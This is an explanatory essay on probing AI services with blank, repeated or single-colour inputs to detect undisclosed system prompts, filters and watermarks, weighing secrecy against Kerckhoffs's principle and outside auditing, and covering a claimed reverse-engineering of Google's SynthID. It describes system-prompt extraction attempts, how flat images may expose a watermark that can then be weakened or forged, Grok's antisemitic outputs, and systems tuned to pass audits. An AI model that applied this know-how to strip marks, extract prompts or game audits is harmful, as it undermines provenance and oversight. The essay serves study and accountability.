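# Blank, repeated and uniform inputs as tests for hidden AI safety layers

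## What hidden safety layers are and why near-empty inputs might reveal them

A person who types a question into a commercial chatbot or image generator is dealing with more than a model. The company that runs the service usually places other software around it: instructions that go in ahead of the question, filters that can block the question or the answer, signals that mark the output as machine-made. Each of these is a *safety layer*, meaning any part of an AI service, beyond the model's own training, that limits, alters or marks what the service takes in or gives out. If the provider has not disclosed that a layer exists, or how it works, it is a *hidden layer*. (Machine learning has an older and unrelated use of that phrase, for the inner rows of units in a neural network.)

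Outsiders have tried to find hidden layers by sending a service near-empty inputs, such as an empty message, one word repeated many times, or a picture in a single flat colour. An input sent to learn about the system, rather than to get a useful answer, is a *probe*. Most people who send probes cannot see the code, the model's weights or the provider's internal documents. They have only *black-box access*, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define as the ability to design inputs, query the system and analyse the resulting outputs. What they can learn from a near-empty probe depends on what each layer does to a request.

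### One request from start to finish

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant how a door lock works, and wants a diagram.

Before the model processes any of this, the software assembles a longer text. It starts with the *system prompt*, a set of instructions from the provider or from the developer who built the product on the provider's model. The user's question follows inside a *chat template*, the fixed text and markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The model receives the whole text as *tokens*, units that are often a word or part of one. Users normally see only their own question. *AISPA* (2026), a proposal for auditing system prompts on behalf of users, describes these prompts as invisible to the end user and rarely disclosed. Anthropic is a partial exception. On its *System prompts* page, it publishes one version of the core prompt for its Claude apps, used for some chats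 with web search turned off, and acknowledges that there are other versions it does not publish. The programmer Simon Willison points out that the published text also omits the descriptions of the tools the model can use.

The question may then pass through a *guardrail*, a separate filter that checks inputs or outputs and can block them. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that Azure OpenAI runs both the prompt and the reply through classifiers that look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at several levels of severity. A blocked prompt produces an error. With newer Claude models, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains, a flagged request returns an ordinary response labelled "refusal", usually with the policy area that triggered it. If another model takes over, the response names that model. This information goes to the developer, and the person asking about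 locks sees only what the developer's app shows, which could be a clear notice or a vague apology. It may also be unclear whose filter it was, because developers can use filters from several companies. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a free OpenAI moderation service that developers can call before or after the main model, and a configurable guardrail that Amazon sells.

If the question gets through, the model writes a reply, which may itself be a refusal it was trained to give. A trained refusal is not a safety layer by the definition above, but it can look just like one. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) note in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that a guardrail's block replaces the model's own reply with a fixed refusal text, so the user sees a refusal in either case, with no indication of which component produced it.

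Some layers act on the model's internal processing as it runs, which makes them even harder to notice. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its documentation described safeguards against using the model to develop rival frontier systems. According to the passage quoted by Willison (2026), these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would make the model less effective by modifying the prompt, steering its internal activity, or adding small sets of extra weights. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. This hidden layer was unusual because the company had announced it in general terms, but a user who triggered it would have received a worse answer with no notice. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make the safeguards visible.

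The reply may next go through an output filter. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, describes a component called Guard that all traffic goes through on the way in and out. If a reply breaks a rule, Guard can send the model an internal repair prompt, check the revised answer and pass on only the corrected text. The user would have no reason to suspect that there was a first draft. Two identical requests may not go through the same layers, because filters can fail. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the data the developer receives includes an error notice.

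Finally, the diagram may carry a *watermark*, a signal that a matching detector can recognise later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes watermarks in images and audio as imperceptible perturbations. The *encoder* adds the signal while the service prepares the diagram. The *detector* is a separate program that someone runs on the file after the request has been handled, perhaps months later. Users learn about the watermark only if they have access to the detector or the provider tells them.

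No probe of this sort will find monitoring that leaves the reply unchanged. OpenAI uses what it calls offline detection alongside trained refusals and system-level classifiers, and Microsoft monitors use of its service for abuse as well as filtering it.

### Why send almost nothing

A *degenerate input* is an input with almost no content or variation. The public cases mostly involve three kinds. People have used blank or nearly blank prompts, such as a single punctuation mark, to try to expose hidden instructions. Repeated tokens have produced strange output from models and triggered filters. People have also used single-colour images to try to isolate watermarks, most prominently Google's SynthID.

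The reasoning behind all of them is a kind of subtraction, and a little notation makes it easier to see where it can fail. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, who work for a company that sells guardrails, write the output of a guarded system as a function of a function: the model *M* turns the input into a reply, and the guardrail *G* turns the reply into what the user gets. Adding the system prompt *s* and the watermark encoder *W*, and leaving out the input filter for simplicity, gives

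output = *W*(*G*(*M*(*s*, *x*)))

where *x* is what the user sent. For an ordinary request, *x* accounts for most of what comes back. An answer about locks is mainly about locks, and any trace of *s*, *G* or *W* is mixed in with it. So the prober makes *x* as close to nothing as possible, or holds it constant, in the hope that whatever remains in the output comes from the layers.

With images, a prober can subtract the expected content almost literally. If a picture should be one flat colour but the returned file varies slightly from pixel to pixel, the variation came from something other than the content. Text has no pixels to subtract, so the prober has to check whether some replies appear more often than they should.

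Near-empty inputs can only reveal layers that act regardless of content. A system prompt is placed before every message, and a watermark encoder may mark every picture. But a blank message contains nothing to trigger a filter for violent content, and the Fable 5 safeguards, which target a narrow field of work, would presumably have stayed inactive too. If an empty probe shows no sign of a filter, that is therefore very weak evidence that the service has none.

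### What else is left when the content is gone

A more serious difficulty is that emptying *x* removes the content but leaves *M* in the formula, so what remains may come from the model's own defaults.

Researchers used near-empty inputs to measure those defaults before anyone used them to look for hidden layers. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) gave a language model two labeled film reviews, one negative and one positive, and then asked it to label the string "N/A". An unbiased model would have been undecided, but this one rated "N/A" 61.8% positive. The paper proposed estimating the bias from such content-free inputs and then removing it. *RBCorr* (2026) explains that this amounts to dividing each answer's probability by the probability it gets when there is no content. For example, if the model rated a review 65% positive, dividing 65 by 61.8 and 35 by 38.2, then rescaling the results to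 total 100%, would lower the rating to about 53%. Someone testing for hidden layers also removes the content to see what remains, but here what remains is the model's own bias, which the tester needs to be absent.

In the same experiment, the bias changed with the choice and order of the examples before the "N/A", so the response to an empty slot depends on the surrounding text. A hidden system prompt is also surrounding text, so it could well shift the response. But an outsider sees only the shifted response and has no unshifted one to compare it with.

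An input that looks empty can still carry information for the model. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which a model judges whether one passage follows from another. When both passages were replaced with "N/A", the model leaned towards yes, probably because the two strings were identical.

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) shows how strong a model's defaults can be. Kwon and Zou gave sixteen language models short openings with no topic, some of them only punctuation, and collected 256,000 continuations. They chose open models so that no provider's system prompt or post-processing could affect the text. Even so, OpenAI's GPT-OSS family wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. DeepSeek's models produced religious text 4.6% of the time, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS, and Qwen's often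 wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Some of the Llama family's repetitive output contained links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. If a closed service had produced any of this text, users could easily have mistaken it for a leaked instruction or a deliberate restriction.

Models that handle images show similar behaviour. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading commercial models questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. The researchers added no system prompt, but the providers may have. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), which covers both blank and wrong images, offers an explanation that needs no hidden layer: training never scores a model's response to such an input, so the model answers as though it had filled in the picture from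 the question. Further training of add-on weights in the language model eliminated the behaviour on blank images, which is consistent with a cause inside the model, but it also led the model to refuse some questions about valid images.

### Why a probe needs a control

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. A tester suspects that a chat service has an undisclosed filter and, before testing, puts the odds at even. The tester sends a blank message and gets a stock apology. Suppose that a service with the filter would give this apology in 90% of trials, and that the same service without it would give it in 60%, because the model often apologises to blank messages anyway. The probability that the filter exists is now

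(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

The tester's confidence that there is a filter has risen only from 50% to 60%. If the apology would appear in just 5% of trials without the filter, the same calculation gives 0.45 / 0.475, or about 95%.

The observation and the assumption about how the filter behaves were the same both times, so the difference came entirely from the *false positive rate*, which is how often the test indicates a filter when there is none. That rate depends on how the service behaves without the filter, which the tester has never seen.

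Repeating the probe gives a better measurement of this service, but it doesn't show how the service would behave without a filter. If the 60% figure for the model without a filter is right, nine apologies in ten independent trials raise the probability of a filter to about 91%. But if that model would also apologise 90% of the time, nine in ten doesn't change the odds, and neither would 900 in 1,000.

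This requires a control, ideally the same model without the suspected layer. Kwon and Zou could run open models without added layers, but testers usually can't do this with a closed service. Casper and colleagues note that auditors with only black-box access cannot study input or output filters separately from the rest of the system. Partial controls are sometimes available. For example, the system prompt updates that Anthropic publishes for its apps do not apply to its API, so comparing the two could help isolate the prompt's effect, although other layers may also differ.

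A control also has to match the tested service in small details. When Kwon and Zou put their topic-free openings inside a standard chat template, the models often stopped rambling and asked what the user wanted, so an open model without its template is a poor stand-in for a chat service. A control may also go out of date within months. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) note in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that GPT-4's accuracy on a test of spotting prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% within three months, and OpenAI published no log of what had changed.

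### The same input from different people

Auditors, curious users and adversaries may all send the same blank message. An auditor wants to know whether the service meets some standard. Casper and colleagues describe audits as structured evaluations meant to identify risks and improve transparency. An auditor who reports a filter that does not exist wrongs the provider and misleads the public. A curious user typically wants to know why the service has started to behave oddly. Fortune mentions one such occasion, earlier in 2026, when developers complained that Anthropic had quietly made changes that degraded its coding tool. An adversary wants to defeat the layer by removing the watermark, extracting the prompt or getting past the filter, and can guess wrong many times because trying again may take only another request.

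The provider, looking at an empty message in its logs, cannot read any of these aims from it.

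## Three views on secrecy and outside testing

Providers rarely explain in detail how their safety layers work, and people who build, break and audit these systems disagree about whether that is acceptable. Some treat secrecy as a legitimate part of the protection. Others hold that a layer should still work when everyone knows its design, as a good cipher does. A third group argues that outside testing cannot settle what a system contains, so auditors need to see the inside. The same engineer could hold all three views, each about a different layer.

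### Secrecy as part of the protection

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind's SynthID team, sets out the case for secrecy in some detail. It describes a watermark that Google had by then put on more than ten billion images and video frames. Google announced the watermark in 2023 but keeps secret the two neural networks that encode and detect it. When the paper came out, only trusted testers could use the verification service.

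The argument begins with a concession. Perfect security is impossible, the team writes, so they concentrated on making the most important attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. The difficulty comes from the difference between two training goals. Write τ for a change that someone makes to an image, such as cropping it, and "error" for the detector's mistakes on the changed image. For everyday robustness, the designers want a low value of

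average over τ of error(τ(image))

For security against a deliberate attacker, they want a low value of

maximum over τ of error(τ(image))

and in both cases the mark has to stay invisible. Engineers can do well on the average by training on many ordinary edits. The maximum is much harder, because the attacker needs only one change that works, and the team describes training against that worst case as largely unsolved.

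Secrecy slows the attacker's search for that change. Someone who has the detector's weights can calculate which small changes will affect it most, in private and as often as they like. Someone who can only submit images has to guess and wait for an answer, and the operator can limit how many guesses they get. Gowal and colleagues therefore rank three ways of deploying a watermark by how much they expose. If one company runs everything internally, it controls the weights, the keys and any matching pairs of marked and unmarked images, which make attacks considerably easier. If it sells watermarking as a service, its customers can produce such pairs, and if it releases the models, anyone can. The team expects watermarks to be so easy to remove when the model is open that forgery becomes the more relevant threat.

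Flaws in watermarks are also hard to fix. Google can update its detector at any time, but it cannot re-mark images already in circulation. A weakness in the encoder therefore lasts as long as those images do, and the team warns that later versions may inherit it. This is a good reason for caution about publishing such weaknesses. Publishing a software flaw is usually defended as a way to get it fixed, and these can be only partly fixed.

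The team relies on testing as well as secrecy. They test against attackers who know more than they expect real ones to know, reasoning that a mark which survives these attackers should survive ordinary ones too. But they also write that, because the system is proprietary, their main goal is to make black-box attacks infeasible at scale. This is more achievable than stopping a determined attacker who has the weights, but it assumes that the weights stay private.

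That assumption could fail suddenly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that working out how to defeat a watermark costs $50,000 and applying the method costs one cent per image. A spammer with 10,000 images would pay about $5 per image, which may be enough to deter them. If someone else then posts the method online, every spammer can use it for one cent per image. Secrecy raises only the cost of discovering the method, which one person has to pay, while a mark that is hard to damage raises the cost per image for everyone. The attacker may not even need to learn the secret. Gowal and colleagues list imitation models among attackers' tools, because an attack developed on an imitation often works on the original.

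### A cipher that may fall into enemy hands

The opposing tradition is much older than machine learning. In January 1883, Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, told the readers of a French military journal that dependence on secrecy was the main defect of their ciphers. Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, and he set six requirements for an army cipher:

1. It must be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically.
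2. It must not require secrecy, and the enemy must be able to capture it without causing trouble.
3. Correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work by telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use.

The second became known as Kerckhoffs's principle, which the mathematician Claude Shannon later put as "the enemy knows the system". In the modern version, as Petitcolas (2023) gives it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, a cipher's security must lie only in the choice of keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

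Kerckhoffs had practical reasons. He used "secret" to mean the tables, codebooks and machines that an army has to hand out to many people, not the key. Any of those people might lose them in battle, so the secret could get out without a traitor. In his short history of the subject, a Spaniard steals the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's commanders, and uses it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs also describes a coded dispatch that reached the French war ministry one Sunday during the Russo-Turkish war. The head of the cipher office was away, so the minister asked a staff officer, his own son, to try reading it without the key, and the son managed it in a few hours.

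Kerckhoffs's principle is narrower than the slogan "no security through obscurity" suggests. He accepted that many clever schemes were good enough for a few people exchanging letters for a short time. He wrote his requirements for a system that commanders across an army would use indefinitely and could not change at will. A safety layer on a public AI service is much closer to the army system, since it may run for years and takes requests from strangers.

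A company can design a system on the assumption that its enemies know everything about it and still keep its documents private. Kerckhoffs, however, thought military schools should teach the method openly and foreign armies should be free to copy it, because officers who had learned to break ciphers would stop making the blunders that give keys away. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, read his article as an early defence of publishing attacks. They also point out that people tend to forget the part of the third requirement about changing the key. Petitcolas generalises from the second and third requirements that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace.

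### Layers that have no key

Some AI safety layers fit this rule well. A typical text watermark has a key, a secret value that influences which word the model picks at each step. The detector uses the same key to look for the resulting pattern. Designers have published the methods behind several such schemes. If a key leaks, the provider can choose another for future text.

The detector also needs the key, so a provider that releases the detector gives away information about its secret. Milis, Sander and colleagues (*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, 2026) note that most providers keep their detectors private for this reason, although nobody had measured how much an attacker would gain from a public one. They measured it and found that the added risk was real but bounded.

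Cryptographers solved a similar problem long ago with digital signatures, which use two keys. The author signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a public key that doesn't help them forge it. The protection can be quantified. In a system with 128-bit security, no attack that takes fewer than about 2¹²⁸ steps (roughly 3 followed by 38 zeros) should succeed. C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, attaches signatures of this kind to images. Anyone can remove them, often by accident, because they are stored alongside the picture rather than in it.

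Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, tried to embed a signature in the image itself that survives ordinary editing, that nobody can forge, and that anyone can check without a secret. They proved that such a mark can exist if certain components exist, including a short numerical summary of an image that stays nearly the same when the image is resized or compressed, but that an attacker cannot match with a different image. Attackers can match existing summaries, and the team concluded that building the full scheme is intractable without a major advance in deep learning. For text, *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) offers a scheme that is unforgeable and publicly checkable, but the signature takes up many tokens and an unrestricted attacker can easily destroy it.

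Gowal and two other members of the SynthID team are among the co-authors of the 2025 paper, and Gowal and colleagues list public detection through signatures as a goal for future work. SynthID's designers therefore seem to accept secrecy more out of necessity than on principle, and would give it up if they could.

In a learned image watermark, the weights of the two networks are both the mechanism and much of the secret. Kerckhoffs warned against this combination. To replace the weights, the provider has to train a new system and still be able to recognise the old marks.

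A learned filter has nothing that behaves like a cipher key. Its weights don't fit the role well, because a filter retrained on similar data will probably share some of the old one's blind spots, whereas an attacker learns nothing about a new, randomly chosen key from an old one. A filter also reveals a little every time it blocks one request and allows another, while a good cipher reveals nothing useful in ordinary operation. Applied strictly, Kerckhoffs's principle would require a filter that withstands attackers who have its weights, which brings back the worst-case training problem that the SynthID team calls largely unsolved.

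A provider can still use the principle to ask what would stop working if the design leaked. If a leak would only save an attacker some guessing, secrecy adds modest protection and is reasonable to use. But secrecy was providing most of the protection if the filter blocks a fixed list of phrases and people can avoid it by changing one word.

System prompts have no key either, but they don't need one. The model reads the prompt in every conversation and may repeat it to the user. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software security non-profit, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or a security control, and to keep passwords and similar data out of it. This closely matches Kerckhoffs's second requirement. Little is lost when somebody reads a prompt that tells the model to be friendly, but putting a database password in a prompt is a mistake even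 if nobody extracts it.

### Providers that publish their prompts

If system prompts need not be secret, providers could publish them, but few do. In April 2026, Willison wrote in *54 posts tagged “system-prompts”* that Anthropic was the only major lab publishing the prompts of its consumer chat systems, in an archive that goes back to July 2024. As noted earlier, the archive is incomplete. Anyone can also read the prompts of some coding tools, including Mistral's Vibe and OpenAI's Codex. The Codex instructions for GPT-5.5 forbid irrelevant mentions of goblins, gremlins and raccoons, a rule that an outsider would have had little reason to test for.

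Elon Musk's company xAI has also put prompts for its Grok chatbot on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but published prompts can mislead readers when they are incomplete. In July 2025, Grok began producing antisemitic posts. Willison read the published prompt and identified some lines as the likely cause, including one about politically incorrect claims. Two days later he reported that xAI had blamed different text, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. That text did not appear in the history of the published prompts. Willison, an experienced outsider, had read the prompt carefully but picked the wrong lines because he had no way of knowing that text was missing.

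Publication helps most when readers can tell whether it is complete. Willison suggested that xAI update its public files automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. That would remove the chance of someone forgetting, but readers would still have to trust that the process covered everything.

Developers who pay for direct access to a model have a reason to want disclosure that has little to do with security. In August 2025, Willison found that GPT-5 could give the day's date through OpenAI's API, although he had not supplied it. He inferred that OpenAI was adding a hidden prompt. He objected to building software on top of instructions he could not read, and said he would mind the prompt much less if he knew what was in it.

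### The objection to marks nobody can read

Critics of undisclosed watermarks worry about what the marks might record. The web essay *Spymarks, not Watermarks* (brand, 2026) uses "spymark" for a hidden signal that makes someone's work traceable without their knowledge or consent, and puts SynthID in that category. It compares spymarks to the dots that some printers have added to their pages since the 1980s, which encode the date, the time and the printer's serial number. Part of the concern is for whistleblowers, who may share a file without realising that it can identify them.

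According to Gowal and colleagues, SynthID-O, the version available to outside partners, can store 136 bits in an image of 512 by 512 pixels. As brand points out, that leaves room for a 64-bit database identifier and 72 bits for correcting errors. Sixty-four bits allow about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ different values, or more than two billion for every person alive, which is more than enough to give each user a number.

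This shows what the mark could carry, but not what Google puts in it. The SynthID team writes that payloads (the data a watermark holds) let a provider distinguish between models and between customers who share the system. That stops short of writing a person's identity into their pictures. But the public can't check what the payload holds, so the privacy objection is strong here. Even someone who accepts every argument for hiding the encoder's weights could ask Google to state what information the payload holds and who can link it to a user, since the answer would help an attacker very little.

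There may be no compromise on removal. brand does not object to the standard data fields in photos and music files, because users can inspect, edit and delete them. But a watermark that users could delete as easily would do little to stop people who want to pass off generated images as real.

Fairoze and colleagues also object that nothing guarantees a proprietary watermark is secure or correct, so people who receive a detection result cannot judge how much weight to give it. They mention that detectors that guess whether text is machine-written have often flagged human writing and harmed the people who wrote it. Those detectors do not rely on watermarks, so their error rates are weak evidence about SynthID's. But a person accused on the basis of either kind of detector faces the same problem, because a secret method is hard to dispute.

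### Letting auditors inside

Casper and colleagues are mainly concerned with what an auditor can legitimately conclude, and they think black-box access supports rather few conclusions. Engineers normally test the parts of a system one at a time so they can trace a fault to its source. A black-box auditor cannot test a filter separately and may not even know it exists.

Their other main point concerns absence. A single bad output proves that a system can fail, but no finite number of good ones proves that it can't, unless the auditor makes further assumptions. The Claude Fable 5 safeguards, with their expected 0.03% of traffic, are a convenient example. A tester who sends *n* ordinary requests, drawn at random from the same traffic, has a chance of

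1 − (1 − 0.0003)ⁿ

of triggering them at least once. For that chance to reach 95%, *n* has to be about 10,000. Even then, the tester would have had to notice that one answer was somewhat worse than the rest. Testers who guess the right topic can do far better, but first they need some reason to guess it.

A provider that knows the test can also prepare for it. Casper and colleagues warn that developers could change a system's behaviour on the test cases and leave the underlying fault in place. An audit passed this way may be worse than none, because it gives the public and regulators false confidence.

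The paper recommends two kinds of access for auditors, and the second matters more for finding hidden layers. *White-box access* lets auditors examine the model's weights and internal activity, and retrain the model to look for dormant abilities. Most discussion of AI auditing concentrates on this kind, but a separate filter leaves no trace in the model's weights. To find one, auditors need *outside-the-box access*, the paper's term for access to code, documentation, deployment details and internal test results. An auditor looking for an undisclosed output filter might learn more from a few hours with the deployment code than from weeks studying the weights.

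Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses through an interface that does not let them copy the weights, or work on the company's premises, as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do at nuclear sites. They also point to financial auditors, who work under confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules. They argue that such measures could make the risk of a leak similar to the risk a company already accepts from its own employees.

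While lobbying over the EU's AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than reading its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. It has some merit, because the code of a learned system reveals little about how the system will behave, and behaviour is what affects people. But the claim is hard to defend for hidden layers, because the code that assembles a prompt or calls a filter is ordinary software, and reading it is the most direct way to find out whether the layer is there.

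In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version of Grok, refused to show its system prompt, unlike the regular version. At first this looked like a deliberate restriction. Then someone else got what appeared to be the prompt, which suggested that the interface had failed to display some of the text. Willison then realised that the model might have found the regular Grok prompt by searching the web. An xAI engineer could probably have settled the question in minutes, but Willison concluded that nobody outside the company could tell which explanation was right.

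Inside access depends on the company's consent or on a law, and Casper and colleagues expect developers to restrict it unless the law requires otherwise. As of early 2024, they knew of no external audit of a leading system that had gone much beyond black-box testing. An inspection's findings can also become outdated quickly, because the provider can add a filter the next day. Anyone can probe the service from outside without permission and repeat the test later.

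### Where the views part

The arguments for secrecy and for inside access are partly compatible. Google could keep SynthID's weights from the public and still show them to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The sharper disagreement is over what everyone else should get to know, and it involves four questions.

The most basic question is whether a near-empty probe isolates the hidden layer. It can if the model could not have produced the output by itself. GPT-5 could not have learned in training what day Willison would write to it, so the date must have come from somewhere else. However, a model may produce an apology or a stray instruction unprompted. The dispute is over how many of the published cases show output that the model could have produced by itself.

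Even a probe that gets a clear, repeatable response may not show where the response comes from. Casper and colleagues think outsiders generally can't tell whether it comes from a safety layer or the model itself. An optimist could reply that providers sometimes label their refusals or sell the same model with fewer layers, and that careful comparison might then identify the source. A user who only wants an answer may not care which component refused, but anyone trying to hold a company to account has to know whose component it was.

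People also disagree about whether publication helps defenders or attackers. Kerckhoffs expected defenders to gain because they would learn from the attacks. The SynthID team's point about images already in circulation suggests an exception for flaws that nobody can repair. The answer therefore depends largely on whether the flaw can be fixed and whether attackers had already found it.

Some layers can be both inspectable and secure. A digital signature is secure even when anyone can inspect it, and a system prompt can be too if the developer keeps secrets out of it. For learned filters and image watermarks, nobody has yet found a substitute for the key. Whether they can be both may depend on whether "inspectable" means open to everyone or only to a few people who have signed an agreement.

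## What single-colour images showed about Google's SynthID watermark

Asking an image generator for a plain black picture is probably the most promising near-empty probe, because the tester knows in advance what the picture should look like. In April 2026, a software developer claimed that he had used about 200 plain pictures from Gemini to work out SynthID, the invisible watermark on Google's AI-generated images. Google denied that his tool could do what he said.

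Google had announced the watermark in 2023, so nobody needed a probe to discover it. The dispute was about how much people could learn from a blank image about how the watermark works.

### How the mark gets into a picture

SynthID's image version adds its watermark to finished pictures. The encoder, a neural network separate from the image model, takes a picture and returns a copy with slightly different pixels. Building the mark into the generation process can avoid any loss of quality, but it ties the mark to one model. Gowal and colleagues preferred a separate encoder because Google wanted a single mark for all its present and future models, and because an add-on is easier to update or switch off. The drawback is that the encoder always changes the picture a little.

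The team trains the encoder and the detector together. Write *f* for the encoder, *g* for the detector and *x* for an unmarked picture. Training tries to minimise the average, over many pictures, of

(error of *g* on *f*(*x*)) + (error of *g* on *x*)

where the right answer is "marked" for *f*(*x*) and "unmarked" for *x*. It does this under the constraint

*d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε

where *d* measures how different the two pictures look to a person, and ε is the largest difference the designers will accept. No engineer draws the pattern. The two networks settle on something that the detector can find and people can't see. Someone who has read the whole paper still doesn't know what the mark looks like, which is a reason to go looking for it in a black square.

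The detector gives each picture a score. In the paper, the team interprets this score by comparing it with scores from pictures whose status they already know. Suppose four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score at least as high as the new one. The calculation is (1 + 4) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.05%, so an unmarked picture would very rarely score this high. The team makes the corresponding comparison with marked pictures, and if the two comparisons don't settle the matter, the system can answer "unclear" instead of "marked" or "unmarked". An attacker who can't get a marked picture declared unmarked might still get it declared unclear.

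### Why a blank picture might expose it

An image file usually stores each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255, where 0 means no light. If the encoder raises some of these numbers by one or two, the change is hard to detect in a photograph of a gravel path, where neighbouring pixels may already differ by dozens. In a picture that should contain only zeros, a program can find every 1 or 2 immediately, even though the picture still looks black to a person.

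A single-colour image also gives the tester something close to a matching pair of marked and unmarked copies, which Google tries to keep private. Google doesn't release the unmarked copies of Gemini's images, but anyone can make an all-black image and compare it with a black one from Gemini.

It is only a near-twin because Gemini's image model may not have made every pixel exactly black before the encoder touched it. Saving a file in a compressed format can alter pixels too. After subtracting black, what the tester has is

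leftover = watermark + the model's own deviations + effects of the file format

Comparing many pictures helps rule out random deviations, which differ from one picture to the next. It can't rule out a regular quirk of the model or the file format, which would recur just as a watermark would. To tell such a quirk from a watermark, a tester would want black pictures from the same model with the watermark encoder switched off. A commenter on the programming forum Hacker News pointed out that outsiders never see unmarked output from Google's models.

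This worry is plausible. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of whether chatbots can recognise AI-generated faces, found that Gemini still identified all its own pictures after the researchers removed every watermark signal they knew of. Gemini's faces apparently carry other recognisable traces. Black squares might not, but nobody has published the comparison that would rule such traces out.

### The defences Google had described

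Six months before the April claim, Gowal and colleagues wrote that attackers might anticipate simple or predictable pictures and use them to remove or forge a watermark. They discussed three defences, and their wording suggests a different degree of commitment to each.

They report that they tie each mark to its picture by penalising the networks during training if a mark taken from one picture would work on another. If this succeeds, a pattern taken from a black square should be of little use on a photograph of a dog.

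The paper recommends including some randomness in the marking process so that similar pictures get different marks. But if someone repeats a request with the same prompt and the same random seed (the number that fixes the generator's random choices), the service should ideally return exactly the same marked picture. Otherwise the person could compare two marks on one picture and learn from the difference. The paper doesn't give the amount of randomness in the deployed system.

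Finally, they write that they *can* decide not to mark certain content, such as nearly uniform images, which software can recognise from basic statistics. Some text watermarks already skip passages where the model had no real choice of words. Leaving flat pictures unmarked also helps Google, because a mark is hard to hide in a picture with little structure, and requiring it to be invisible there makes the whole system less robust. Little is lost by leaving these pictures unmarked, since a fake black square will deceive few people.

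But the paper says only "can". PPC Land's *Explaining SynthID* (2026), a guide from a marketing news site, reports that Google deliberately leaves near-uniform images unmarked. Google's help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, comes closer to confirming this. It lists "Not enough details to watermark" as a common reason for an unclear result, with very simple or abstract content as the example. This implies that some simple pictures go unmarked, but the page doesn't specify which ones or when this began.

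One user's account is consistent with this. A Hacker News commenter asked Nano Banana, Google's image generator, for pure white and pure black pictures in February 2026 and found no recognisable mark. As far as the commenter could recall, every pixel was exactly white or exactly black. This is weak evidence, but a file of nothing but zeros cannot contain a watermark, so if the memory is right, Google left at least some flat pictures unmarked. The developer's pictures evidently weren't all zeros. Both accounts could be true if Google changed its rule, if the two people used different models, or if the developer's pictures were just uneven enough to be marked.

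### What the developer said, and what Google denied

The developer, who goes by the username Aloshdenny, published his code and an account of how he wrote it. Jess Weatherbed reported on his account in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* (The Verge, 14 April 2026). He said he needed only about 200 images from Gemini, with no neural networks or inside access. In pure black images, he wrote, "every nonzero pixel is literally just the watermark staring back at you." He claimed he could use the pattern he found there to weaken the watermark in other Gemini images or add it to images Gemini had not made.

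Google's spokesperson, Myriam Khan, replied that it was "incorrect to say this tool can systematically remove SynthID watermarks", and called the watermark robust and effective. The word "systematically" leaves open the possibility that the tool sometimes succeeds. In the statement The Verge printed, Khan also didn't deny that plain pictures show a pattern, and she gave no test results.

Aloshdenny had conceded much of this himself. He had not managed to delete the mark, and the best he could do was stop the detector from finding it. He took this as a sign of good engineering. He thought SynthID's designers were trying to make misuse too much trouble for most people, and Gowal and colleagues state a similar aim.

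Weatherbed, who said she had not tried the tool, judged that nobody had reverse-engineered SynthID well enough for an unskilled person to download something and strip or add the mark at will. That seems right given what was public at the time, but "reverse-engineered" covers several claims, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

### A visible pattern that recurs

The best-supported claim is that some plain pictures from Gemini contain a faint pattern. Aloshdenny published enhanced images that show it, and Gowal and colleagues found that pictures with little structure are hard to mark invisibly, which is an independent reason to expect one. The evidence that the pattern is a watermark is weaker. In his remark about nonzero pixels, Aloshdenny assumes that everything other than black came from the encoder, which ignores the other two terms in the sum above.

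There is also decent evidence that the pattern recurs. A Hacker News critic who found fault with nearly everything else in the project called its observations about consistency across images interesting. While developing SynthID at Google, Gowal and colleagues regularly tested whether they could pick out the watermarked image in a pair. They aimed for a success rate near 50%, the rate expected from guessing, but note that they got better at spotting marks because they usually knew what those of a particular version looked like. So versions of SynthID did have a recognisable look, at least to their developers before release.

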